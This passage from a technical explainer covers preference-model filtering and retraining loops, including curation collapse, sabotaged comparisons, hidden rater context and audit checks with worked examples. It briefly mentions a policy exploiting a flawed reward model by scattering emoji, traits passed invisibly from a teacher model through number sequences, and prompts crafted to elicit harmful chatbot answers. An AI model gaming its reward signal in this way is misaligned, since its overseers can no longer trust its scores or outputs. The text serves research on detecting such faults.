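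Reading the number sequences more closely doesn't help. An engineer would need to know that the teacher had been told to love cats, just as they would need to know about the encouraging prompt behind GPT-4o-mini's honest programs. Neither fact is in the text that a preference model scores. A filter can use these facts only if the engineer has recorded which model wrote each demonstration and under what instructions.

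## What happens when filtered outputs train the next model?

Developers of language models often filter more than once. They train a model on its best answers, have the new model write more, and filter those too. In the programming tests described earlier, repeated rounds helped far more than a single one. But repetition also compounds any other trait the filter selects for.

Filtered outputs can end up training the next model without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, and later models can train on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when this process repeats.

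### What one round does

Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model produces output x after t rounds of retraining. In each round the model draws K outputs, and a user or a preference model picks one of them. If r is the score, the probability of picking output k is

e^r(x_k) / ( e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K) ).

With K = 2, the selection rule is the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike best-of-n, it sometimes picks an output that doesn't have the highest score. The next model then learns to imitate the selected outputs.

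When K is very large, the denominator is close to K times the average of e^r. The new distribution is then

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) e^r(x) / E_t[e^r].

Each round multiplies every probability by e^r and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is what a filter does if it keeps outputs at a rate proportional to e^r.

Suppose 10% of outputs have a trait that adds 0.69 to the score. Since e^0.69 is about 2, the odds of the trait double every round:

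| Rounds | Odds | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

The calculation is the same for any trait. Five rounds turn a poor model into a fairly good one if the trait is a correct proof, but if it is a confident tone that the judges happen to like, they make most answers sound confident whether or not they are right. The average score rises by the same amount in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to tell which has happened.

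Giving users fewer outputs to choose from slows the process. If they choose between only two each time, the trait reaches 34% after five rounds instead of 78%.

### Why the score rises until nothing varies

The covariance rule for a single filter gives the size of each step. When the keep rate is proportional to e^r, the average of e^r changes by its covariance with itself, which is its variance, divided by its average:

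E_{t+1}[e^r] − E_t[e^r] = Var_t[e^r] / E_t[e^r].

For smaller K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least

(K − 1)/K × Var_t[e^r] / e^r\*,

where r\* is the highest score the starting model can reach. Selection needs differences to work on. In the doubling example, the share grows slowly at first because few outputs have the trait, fastest when about half do, and slowly again when nearly all do.

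The theorem concerns the average of e^r, which gives extra weight to high scores. The average of r also rises, because a higher score always increases the chance of selection, but the rise is not necessarily proportional to the variance of r.

The rise stops only when the variance is zero, meaning every output has the same score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this final score is r\*. If the starting model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, the loop ends with a model that produces only those outputs, in their original proportions, and none that score even slightly lower.

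The proof assumes that the score never changes, that each model has unlimited data, and that each model reproduces its training distribution exactly. With limited data, outputs can also disappear by chance. If an output makes up 0.1% of the distribution and a round keeps 2,500 examples, there is an 8% chance that the output is not among them, even if the selection is neutral. A model that reproduces its data exactly would never produce that output again.

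### A fault that outlasts the others

The cube-stacking example shows how this can undo an initial improvement. The filter kept 80% of correct demonstrations, 20% of those with slips and 95% of the early releases, which the judges liked. Suppose the trained policy now stacks cubes, the same filter selects from its attempts, and the next policy imitates the attempts it keeps.

| Rounds | Correct | Random slip | Early release | All errors |
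|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 89.2% | 4.2% | 6.6% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 0.3% | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 87.1% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 74.2% | 0.0% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 20 | 34.0% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |

The first two rounds remove most of the slips, which more than makes up for the extra early releases. After that, hardly any slips remain, and each further round replaces correct attempts with early releases. The policy is therefore best after two rounds. The engineer needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the judges to find this out, because the judges would prefer the policy from round 20.

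### The link to reinforcement learning

When K is very large, t rounds multiply the starting distribution by e^r a total of t times, so p_t is proportional to p_0 e^(tr). Reinforcement learning from human feedback can produce the same distribution. It usually looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ p_0),

the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π\* be the distribution proportional to p_0 e^(r/β), and let Z be the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into

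β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore proportional to p_0 e^(r/β), which matches the loop after t rounds when β = 1/t. One round corresponds to a penalty of 1, five rounds to 0.2 and ten rounds to 0.1.

An engineer who avoids reinforcement learning because it can over-optimise a flawed score may run into the same problem with repeated filtering. Stopping the filtering early has the same effect as a strong penalty in reinforcement learning.

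Repeated filtering also weakens the limit on how common rare harms can become. With K candidates per round, an output can become up to K^t times as common after t rounds, or 1,024 times as common with four candidates and five rounds.

### An experiment with images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator made 50,000 new images, the K-choice rule kept 2,500, and the researchers retrained the generator on those. A classifier with 92.39% test accuracy supplied the scores.

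In the first test, the score was five times the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds the output collapsed to airplanes, as the theory predicts.

The second test used the classifier's confidence as the score, regardless of class. This score does not explicitly favour any class, but a classifier is surer about some classes than others. The class shares became more and more unequal, and three independent runs gave similar results. Some classes spread because they came with high confidence, just as the tilted gripper spread in the earlier example because it came with the stacking skill that the judges liked.

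Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, went up, so the individual images did not seem to get worse. But a measure that compares the whole set of generated images with the real set got much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the unequal class shares. Someone inspecting the images one at a time could easily have missed the problem.

The experiment supports the theory in a simple setting, with a classifier in place of human judges. Human judges may have more varied tastes than a classifier, but they are not necessarily representative. For example, one preference model for filtering web images was trained on a set of human image ratings. Ferbach and colleagues note that the documentation for those ratings includes a warning that the raters lacked diversity.

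### Mixing in original data

Adding original data to every round holds the loop back. If a share α of the training data is original and the rest comes from the selection, the doubling example no longer runs to 100%:

| Original data in each round | Where the trait settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 67% | 16% |

Mixing original data into the training set limits improvement as much as it limits the spread of a bias. If the filter favors correct proofs and half the training data is original, the model ends up giving correct proofs only 25% of the time.

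Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence test with two thirds real images and one third selected ones. The classes stayed roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

They also prove a permanent limit on how common any output can become if the selected data make up less than 1/K of the total, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates and 10% selected data, no output can become more than 1.5 times as common as it was in the original data.

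*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) uses the same condition. It proves that if the original data make up more than (K − 1)/K of the total, the loop approaches a single end point, and a small change in the scores moves that end point only slightly. With four candidates, the threshold is 75%. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

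Without original data, the end point can depend on tiny differences in score. Suppose two styles are equally common and have equal scores, so the loop leaves them at 50% each. If the preference model overrates one style by 0.01, that style eventually replaces the other. This would take hundreds of rounds, but with an error of 0.1 it would take only a tenth as many.

### Judges who disagree, err or sabotage

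The selectors in a real loop do not all want the same thing. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a loop in which a share m of the picks follows some other score s, because of mistakes or sabotage. For large K, the average of e^r then changes in each round by

(1 − m) Var[e^r] / E[e^r] + m Cov[e^r, e^s] / E[e^s].

The first term comes from the users whose preferences the engineer wants to follow, and it is never negative. The second depends on the covariance between their score and the other score, s. If some people pick at random, s is constant and the covariance is zero, so the loop slows down but keeps its direction. A positive covariance speeds the loop up, while a negative one works against it, and Wei and Zhang show that the loop may then fail to reach the users' favourite outputs.

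However, it does not have to fail. Suppose that in the doubling example some judges dislike the trait as strongly as the others like it. If they make a fifth of the picks, the trait still takes over completely. If they make two fifths, it settles at 80%, and if they make half, it settles at 50%.

This calculation also applies when judges honestly disagree. If 60% of judges prefer one style and 40% the other, both styles survive, but the majority's style makes up 80% of the output. Once the majority reaches two thirds, the minority's style disappears. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) likewise reports that selecting by several preferences can preserve diversity, and that diversity declines quickly when one objective dominates.

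Wei and Zhang tested their theory on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who gave airplanes 10 points and each later class one point less than the one before. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and was retrained on the 25,000 that passed selection. The average score rose steadily before any comparisons were altered. They then reversed a fifth of the comparisons, chosen either at random or to do the most damage.

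With random reversals, the average score rose slightly and then fluctuated. The generator still made a reasonable number of images from the two favourite classes, although results varied considerably between runs. With targeted reversals, the score fell continuously, and the generator ended up making mostly images from the three least popular classes. Both cases had the same number of wrong comparisons, so the difference came from which comparisons were wrong. Targeted reversals were also harmful on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

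Adding real images during targeted sabotage brought the class shares closer to those in the real data, but not closer to what the users preferred. Original data can keep a retraining loop near its starting point, but it contains no information about which direction the judges should have chosen.

### When several models train on each other's output

Text and images on the web come from many models with different users. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train partly on each other's selected outputs. They prove that the pair settles into a stable state if both use enough real data, but the proof assumes smoothness and convexity conditions that large neural networks may not meet. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) also finds that real data limits drift in networks of models.

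When two models train on each other's answers, more human selection can leave a model less aligned with its own users. Suppose additional selection makes model A's answers one unit more accurate and one unit shorter. Model B trains on those answers, and each unit of shortening makes B's answers 1.5 units less accurate. A then trains on B's answers and loses 1.5 units of accuracy, which leaves it half a unit less accurate than before the additional selection.

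Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of the same kind, but its models would never settle, because deviations from the balance point in one direction grow by a factor of about 1.6 each time they pass through both models. In a larger simulation that did settle, more selection for one model helped that model at both interaction strengths they examined closely, but harmed the other model when the interaction was strong.

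The evidence that users' selections can harm their own model comes mainly from an experiment on CIFAR-10. It used two generators, one with users who liked warm colours and one with users who liked cool colours. Each trained on 8,000 images per round, half of them real and half selected. The researchers then gave the warm-colour model 2,000 more selected images per round, raising the selected share of its data from 50% to 60%.

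Researchers compared six arrangements of two models, varying the share of each model's selected images that came from the other. When at most 30% of the warm-colour model's selected images came from the other model, the extra selection raised its score. In one arrangement with a larger share, the extra selection lowered its score. In another, where the models depended on each other most heavily, both scores stayed low and the extra selection made little difference.

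The scores measured little besides colour, so a higher score did not mean a better image generator. In some arrangements, a growing number of images turned into nearly uniform patches with no recognisable object, even though at least 40% of the training images were real.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two small language models, one that summarised articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on text from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, possibly because practice on short texts has little effect on how a model summarises long ones. The researchers describe their experiments as stress tests and existence proofs. The image experiment shows that more human selection does not always help, but it does not show how often more selection does harm among models in use.

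## Which assumptions must hold, and how can they be checked?

Filtering can help or harm a policy, depending on conditions that an engineer can partly check before training. A filter that works well overall may still fail on one subject, one group of demonstrators or one kind of fault, so most of these checks involve examining parts of the data separately.

### Scores must be comparable across prompts

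Judges usually compare two answers to the same prompt. If r(x, y) is the preference model's score for answer y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) gives the same Bradley-Terry loss for any c(x), because c(x) cancels in every such comparison. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two such scores equivalent and describes this ambiguity as well known. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), proves the same result. The undetermined constant does no harm in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because Rafailov and colleagues show that equivalent scores lead to the same best policy, but it can do a lot of harm in a filter that pools answers from different prompts.

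Suppose judges compare only answers to the same prompt, and the two answers to prompt A score 2 and 3 while the two answers to prompt B score −1 and 0. A cut-off of 1 keeps both answers to A and neither answer to B. Adding 3 to both of B's scores would fit the judges' verdicts just as well, but the same cut-off would then keep all four answers. If B stands for every question about tax law, filtering on the original scores removes tax law from the training data. Keeping the top-scoring half of all answers would also remove it. Robot data have the same problem if judges compare demonstrations only within a task, because adding a constant to all of one task's scores doesn't change how well they fit the verdicts.

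In real preference models, the per-prompt constants are not arbitrary, because one network scores every prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether these constants contain useful information. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and used each of six preference models to select the highest-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts. The selected answers had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then removed the constants by subtracting the average score of twelve other answers to a prompt from all of that prompt's scores. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

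So removing the constants is not always a good idea. Some HelpSteer prompts had better answers than others, and the raw scores reflected part of that difference. About 26% of the variation in human ratings was between prompts. In HelpSteer2, almost none of the variation in human ratings was between prompts, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores was. At 50%, differences between prompts account for as much of the variation in scores as differences between answers to the same prompt. If these prompt effects are unrelated to quality, the earlier table for four answers per prompt suggests that choosing the highest-scoring answer to each prompt is better than choosing the highest-scoring answers overall.

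A simple test is to have people rate a random sample of answers from many prompts on one absolute scale, then compare how much the ratings and the scores vary between prompts. An engineer can also list the fraction of answers kept for each subject. If the filter keeps 60% of the cooking answers and 5% of the tax answers, experts should check whether the tax answers are that much worse. Engineers should also recheck the cut-off for every dataset. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, cut-offs that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, the cut-offs for five of the six models kept 46% to 60%.

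The usual benchmark for preference models does not test whether scores are comparable across prompts, because it measures only how often a model correctly ranks two answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score toward its average human rating. The model without the term ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% correct against 75.3%), but the answers it kept when filtering across prompts had ratings 0.12 points lower.

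The safest remedy is to rank answers only within each prompt. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) chose best-of-n for this reason in *RAFT*, calling comparison across prompts "meaningless" for this kind of preference model. They also tested their method after shifting the scores of all answers to about a fifth of the prompts and adding random noise. It still worked well, since shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount can't change which one scores highest.

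Alternatively, judges can compare answers to different prompts, which fixes the constants relative to one another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. But the judges then need a clear question, because a preference for a good poem over an adequate answer about tax may only show that the judge likes poems.

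### One order of quality must exist

A preference model gives each demonstration one score, which makes sense only if the judges are all trying to report the same ranking. Often they are not, because their verdicts depend on something the model isn't given, such as who the judge is or which instructions they had. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context" and work out what a model learns when it is present.

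Let P(a, b) be the share of all judges who prefer a to b, and let r be the fitted score. Assume that every pair is equally likely to come up and that the data are unlimited. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which for each demonstration a means that

Σ_b sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a, b).

The right-hand side is the number of wins a would have if it met every other demonstration once. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so demonstrations with more wins on average have higher scores, whatever the reasons behind the verdicts. Voting theorists call ranking by average wins the Borda count.

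Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a painkiller that is dangerous to take with blood thinners. Some answers state the dose briefly, some ramble before stating it, and some add a long warning about blood thinners. Of the judges, 70% take no other medicine and would rather not read the warning, while the other 30% take blood thinners and need it.

| Answer | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted score |
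|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 85% | 1.82 |
| Rambling | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 35% | 0.16 |
| With warning | 8 | 10 | 8.6 | 30% | 0 |

The answer with the warning has the highest average value but the lowest score, because verdicts record only which answer a judge prefers, not by how much. If the three kinds of answer are equally common and the filter keeps the top two thirds, it removes every answer with a warning. This happens even when no judge makes a mistake, and collecting more verdicts would not change it.

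Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. They also show that if hidden context only adds random variation with the same distribution for every demonstration, the fitted ranking is normally the ranking by average value. The painkiller example breaks this condition because each answer without the warning is worth 8 points less to people who take blood thinners than to others, while the answer with the warning is worth 2 points more to them.

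To detect hidden context, the researchers train a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They then calculate

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within an answer's range).

A low r² means that judges value the same answer very differently. In one test, the dataset combined choices from judges who had picked the more helpful answer with choices from judges who had picked the less harmful one. r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 on both together. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order. Because the values depend on the version used, no single r² separates good data from bad, and the measure is useful mainly for comparing datasets with the same version.

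Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest selecting answers by the low end of their range of scores, so that an answer scores well only if nearly all judges would accept it. They tested this with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 13% for the better of their two cautious models. But this would probably not help in the painkiller example. The model learns only from comparisons, and 70% of the judges rank the answer with the warning last while 30% rank it first. That answer therefore looks like the most disputed of the three, and a cautious rule would drop it first.

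Recording the context is a better remedy there. An engineer who knows which judges take blood thinners can train a separate preference model for each group and keep the answers that each model ranks highest. If the prompt also includes whether the user takes blood thinners, the policy can learn when to give the warning.

### Judgements must be stable

Even a single judge may not rank quality consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once, on a scale up to 100.

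In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the figure was 36%, but this overstates the problem because in four of the seven pairs of prompts, one prompt really was more harmful. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

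Ghafouri and colleagues report that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms judges gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Averaging across judges would mostly cancel random instability, but not a systematic difference like this one. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

Consistency doesn't prove that a judge is right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look strict, and will also look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary. Removing inconsistent judges could therefore replace random error with a bias toward strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them improves preference models. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their figures come from ratings, so they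 don't measure how stable pairwise verdicts are.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that drift may also occur because stress or distressing material changes what judges reward. They offer a hypothesis and an audit plan, but no measurements of their own. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. Still, even a small shared shift would matter. If a fifth of the verdicts come from judges under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 points. If the answers are otherwise evenly matched, this adds about 0.12 to the difference in their scores, and collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce it.

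The audit checks whether judges' verdicts change over time. If strain affects judges, their verdicts should drift during a session or after a run of disturbing prompts, and the drift should remain after controlling for changes in topic, instructions and the model that wrote the answers. Stable verdicts would count against this hypothesis. An engineer needs timestamps and judge identifiers for this, and should start recording them before the comparisons begin.

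A cheaper test is to show each judge some pairs twice, on different days and with the two demonstrations in the opposite order. If a judge flips a share e of the verdicts at random on pairs with a clear winner, the two verdicts agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

When a judge sees the same pair twice with the order swapped, 82% agreement between the two verdicts suggests that 10% of verdicts are flips, and 68% agreement suggests 20%. Swapping the order also exposes a judge who always picks the left option, since their two verdicts will never agree. Rewording the prompt tests whether the verdict depends on the phrasing. But none of these tests detects a judge who consistently applies the wrong standard. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, so an engineer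 has to ask them what they think the instructions mean.

When users supply the comparisons, the engineer usually can't ask them to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead show each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Let μ be the rate at which attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer, and η a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. The user then picks the stronger model's answer with probability

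1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If μ is 70%, a user who picks that option 62% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.6. The method then drops the verdicts of users with low estimated attentiveness.

This check has two weaknesses. First, the verdicts alone can't separate μ from η, since fully attentive users with μ = 60% produce the same overall result as users with η = 0.2 and μ = 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of expert verdicts, but with 50 verdicts and a true value of 60%, the margin of error is about ±14 points. Second, the method assumes that the models rank the same way for every user. If the weaker model adds warnings about blood thinners more often, attentive users who need those warnings would prefer it and look careless. The engineer would then remove users whose verdicts could have preserved the warnings.

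### Judges must see what matters

Judges cannot penalise faults that don't show in what they are given, such as flawed reasoning behind a correct answer or a gamble that happened to win. Agreement between judges is no evidence against this problem, because people who watch the same incomplete recording tend to miss the same things.

An engineer can test whether judges penalize a fault by adding it to copies of good demonstrations, pairing each copy with its original, and mixing the pairs into the judges' normal work. If judges choose the intact version in only 52 of 100 pairs, they can't see that fault or don't mind it. The test checks each fault separately, but it covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

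An engineer can also find unexpected faults by having two groups judge the same pairs and giving one group more information, such as a second camera view, the force on the gripper or the full reasoning behind an answer. Some verdicts change whenever people judge pairs again, so the engineer needs a baseline. If adding the camera view changes 25 of 100 verdicts and repeating the judgments without it changes 10, the view probably matters.

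The obvious remedy is to give all judges the missing information. If that takes too long, a separate automatic check can remove the faulty demonstrations, so that a high score for something else can't make up for the fault. Where an outcome may have been lucky, judges should see several attempts that began with the same decision. If the demonstrations contain no trace of the problem, as with the number sequences from the model told to love cats, the only protection is a record of which model wrote each demonstration and under what instructions.

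### Judges must not share the demonstrators' faults

Judges may see a fault clearly and still like it, as they did with the early releases in the cube-stacking example. Somebody outside both groups has to label demonstrations to find such faults, or the engineer has to measure the outcome directly. A force sensor under the cube would detect a hard landing whether or not anyone considers it a fault.

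When the same people record and judge demonstrations, the engineer can also test whether they vote for their own habits. The engineer divides them into those who often release the cube early and those who rarely do, then compares how often each group votes for an early release. If the first group chooses it in 70% of comparisons and the second in 45%, people are probably voting for their own habits, and the engineer should at least exclude the first group from judging. If both groups choose it in 70% of comparisons, replacing one group of judges with the other will not help.

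Outside experts can share the annotators' bias, especially if they trained in the same place. Comparing opinions won't reveal a bias that everyone shares, so at least one check should rely on a physical measurement, a formal test or the consequences of the action.

### Good behaviour must be present, and enough of it must remain

A filter can only select what the demonstrators did. Dong and colleagues cite a result from reinforcement learning theory that a policy can compete with the best one only if the data cover every situation and action that the best policy may visit. An engineer can't check all of these, but can check each important kind of situation. If experts examine 60 demonstrations of a situation and find none that is good, the true share of good ones is probably below 5%. (The general rule is that zero out of n means less than about 3/n, with 95% confidence.)

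Whether the data contains enough good answers depends on the filter. If 1% of a model's answers to a hard prompt are good, best-of-30 has only a 26% chance of drawing one, and otherwise it keeps a bad answer. The remedy is to collect better examples from more skilled people or a stronger model. Dong and colleagues also draw new answers from the policy after each round of training, which helps if the policy has improved.

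The amount of data left for each situation also needs checking, since a strict filter can remove nearly all the examples of a rare or hard situation. An engineer can set a minimum number of demonstrations for each situation and keep the highest-scoring ones until that minimum is met. Some of these will still have low scores, so experts should review those before they are included.

### Measuring the keep rates before training

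To check the finished filter on the actual dataset, an engineer can draw a random sample of all the demonstrations, including those the filter would drop. Independent experts label each one as correct or as having a particular fault, without seeing the preference model's score. These labels must stay out of the model's training data, or the filter will look better than it is. The engineer then counts how many demonstrations of each kind the filter keeps.

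The sample has to be large enough for each group of demonstrators and each fault that matters. To estimate a keep rate k to within a margin m with 95% confidence requires about

n = 1.96² k(1 − k) / m²

demonstrations of that kind. The product k(1 − k) is largest at k = 0.5, which is the safe value to use when k is unknown. A margin of 20 percentage points then needs 24 faulty demonstrations, and a margin of 10 points needs 96.

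Suppose 20 beginners have recorded 100 demonstrations each, and the engineer expects early releases in about 6% of them. To find 24 early releases, the experts have to label about 24/0.06 = 400 demonstrations. To find 96, they would have to label 1,600 of the 2,000. The engineer settles for 400, with these results:

| | In the sample | Kept | Keep rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
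| Correct | 280 | 224 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| Random slip | 96 | 15 | 16% | 10% to 24% |
| Early release | 24 | 21 | 88% | 69% to 96% |
| Total | 400 | 260 | 65% | |

The filter keeps 80% of correct demonstrations (φ = 0.80) and 36 of the 120 faulty ones (ψ = 0.30). By the formula for the remaining error share, filtering reduces errors among the beginners from 30% to 14%. But the filter keeps 88% of the early releases and only 64% of everything else, so early releases rise from 6% to 8%. The interval for the early-release keep rate starts at 69%, which is still above 64%, so a sample of 400 is enough to show that the filter makes this fault more common, although it gives only a rough estimate of the keep rate.

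The formula assumes that the labelled demonstrations are independent, but one operator's demonstrations resemble each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for correlated judges that also applies here. With n demonstrations from each operator and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample is worth its size divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With 20 demonstrations from each beginner and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 400 labels carry as much information as about 138 independent ones, and the overall intervals become 1.7 times as wide. Labelling fewer demonstrations from each of more operators gives more information per label. If all 24 early releases came from two people, they would be weak evidence about beginners in general. The correction can be much larger for judges. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 judges in groups of 200 with the same correlation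 provide only as much information as 48 independent judges.

The engineer would repeat the calculation for experienced operators, since a filter that works for one group may fail for another. Two experts should independently label some of the demonstrations. If they often disagree about what counts as a fault, φ and ψ have no clear meaning until the experts settle on a definition.

### Comparing features and strictness

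The earlier comparison of feature averages before and after filtering needs no expert labels if a program can measure the feature, such as length, duration, subject, source or formatting. The comparison can also cover the entire dataset, so the difference has no sampling error.

Dong and colleagues caught a fault in an early version of their preference model when they noticed that measures of the filtered data's diversity were falling quickly. The model wrongly favoured answers with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began to put both in random places. The researchers then cleaned or deleted the affected answers before training on them.

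Filtering can change a feature of the data for a good reason. If the bad demonstrations contain a lot of fumbling, for example, removing them should make the remaining ones shorter on average. To check whether the filter is biased, the engineer can take only the demonstrations that experts labelled correct and compare how often the filter keeps short and long ones. If it keeps 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones, it probably favours shortness itself.

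The next step is to vary the keep fraction q, for example from 70% to 10%, and recalculate the error share and the feature averages each time. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski test filters over this range and use the average quality of all the data as the baseline, since random selection would achieve that. If the error share falls as q drops to 30% but rises as q drops further, the highest scores are unreliable, as in the earlier table of cut-offs.

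At strict settings such as q = 10%, only about 40 of the 400 sampled demonstrations are kept, so a measured error share of 14% could mean a true share anywhere from about 6% to 28%. The experts can narrow this range by labeling another 200 demonstrations from the top tenth. The engineer will choose the setting that looks best, and some of its advantage will be luck, so the engineer should check the choice against a fresh set of labels.

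### The random control

Better data do not guarantee a better policy. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned models on data selected with and without the prompt constants and found no difference, although the constants had improved the selection. The last check before full training is therefore a small training run with three policies: one trained on the filtered data, one on a random subset of the same size, and one on all the data.

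The random subset separates the effect of having less data from the effect of choosing it well. Suppose the policy trained on filtered data succeeds in 65% of attempts, the one trained on the random subset in 50%, and the one trained on all the data in 60%. Having less data lowered the success rate by 10 points, and choosing the data well raised it by 15. Without the random subset, the engineer would see only a gain of 5 points and might conclude that the filter hardly works. In this case, it may help to collect more data and apply the same filter.

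If the engineer wants to know whether the filter picks good demonstrations within a subject or task, the random subset should have the same number of demonstrations for each one as the filtered set. Comparing the filtered set with a second random subset, drawn without this restriction, would show the combined effect of choosing subjects or tasks and choosing demonstrations within them.

The number of test attempts matters as much as the number of labels. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 65% requires about 170 attempts for each policy. Detecting a difference between 50% and 80% requires about 40. Many of the robot experiments described earlier used only 10 or 20, which is enough to detect that a filter ruins the policy but not that it makes the policy slightly worse.
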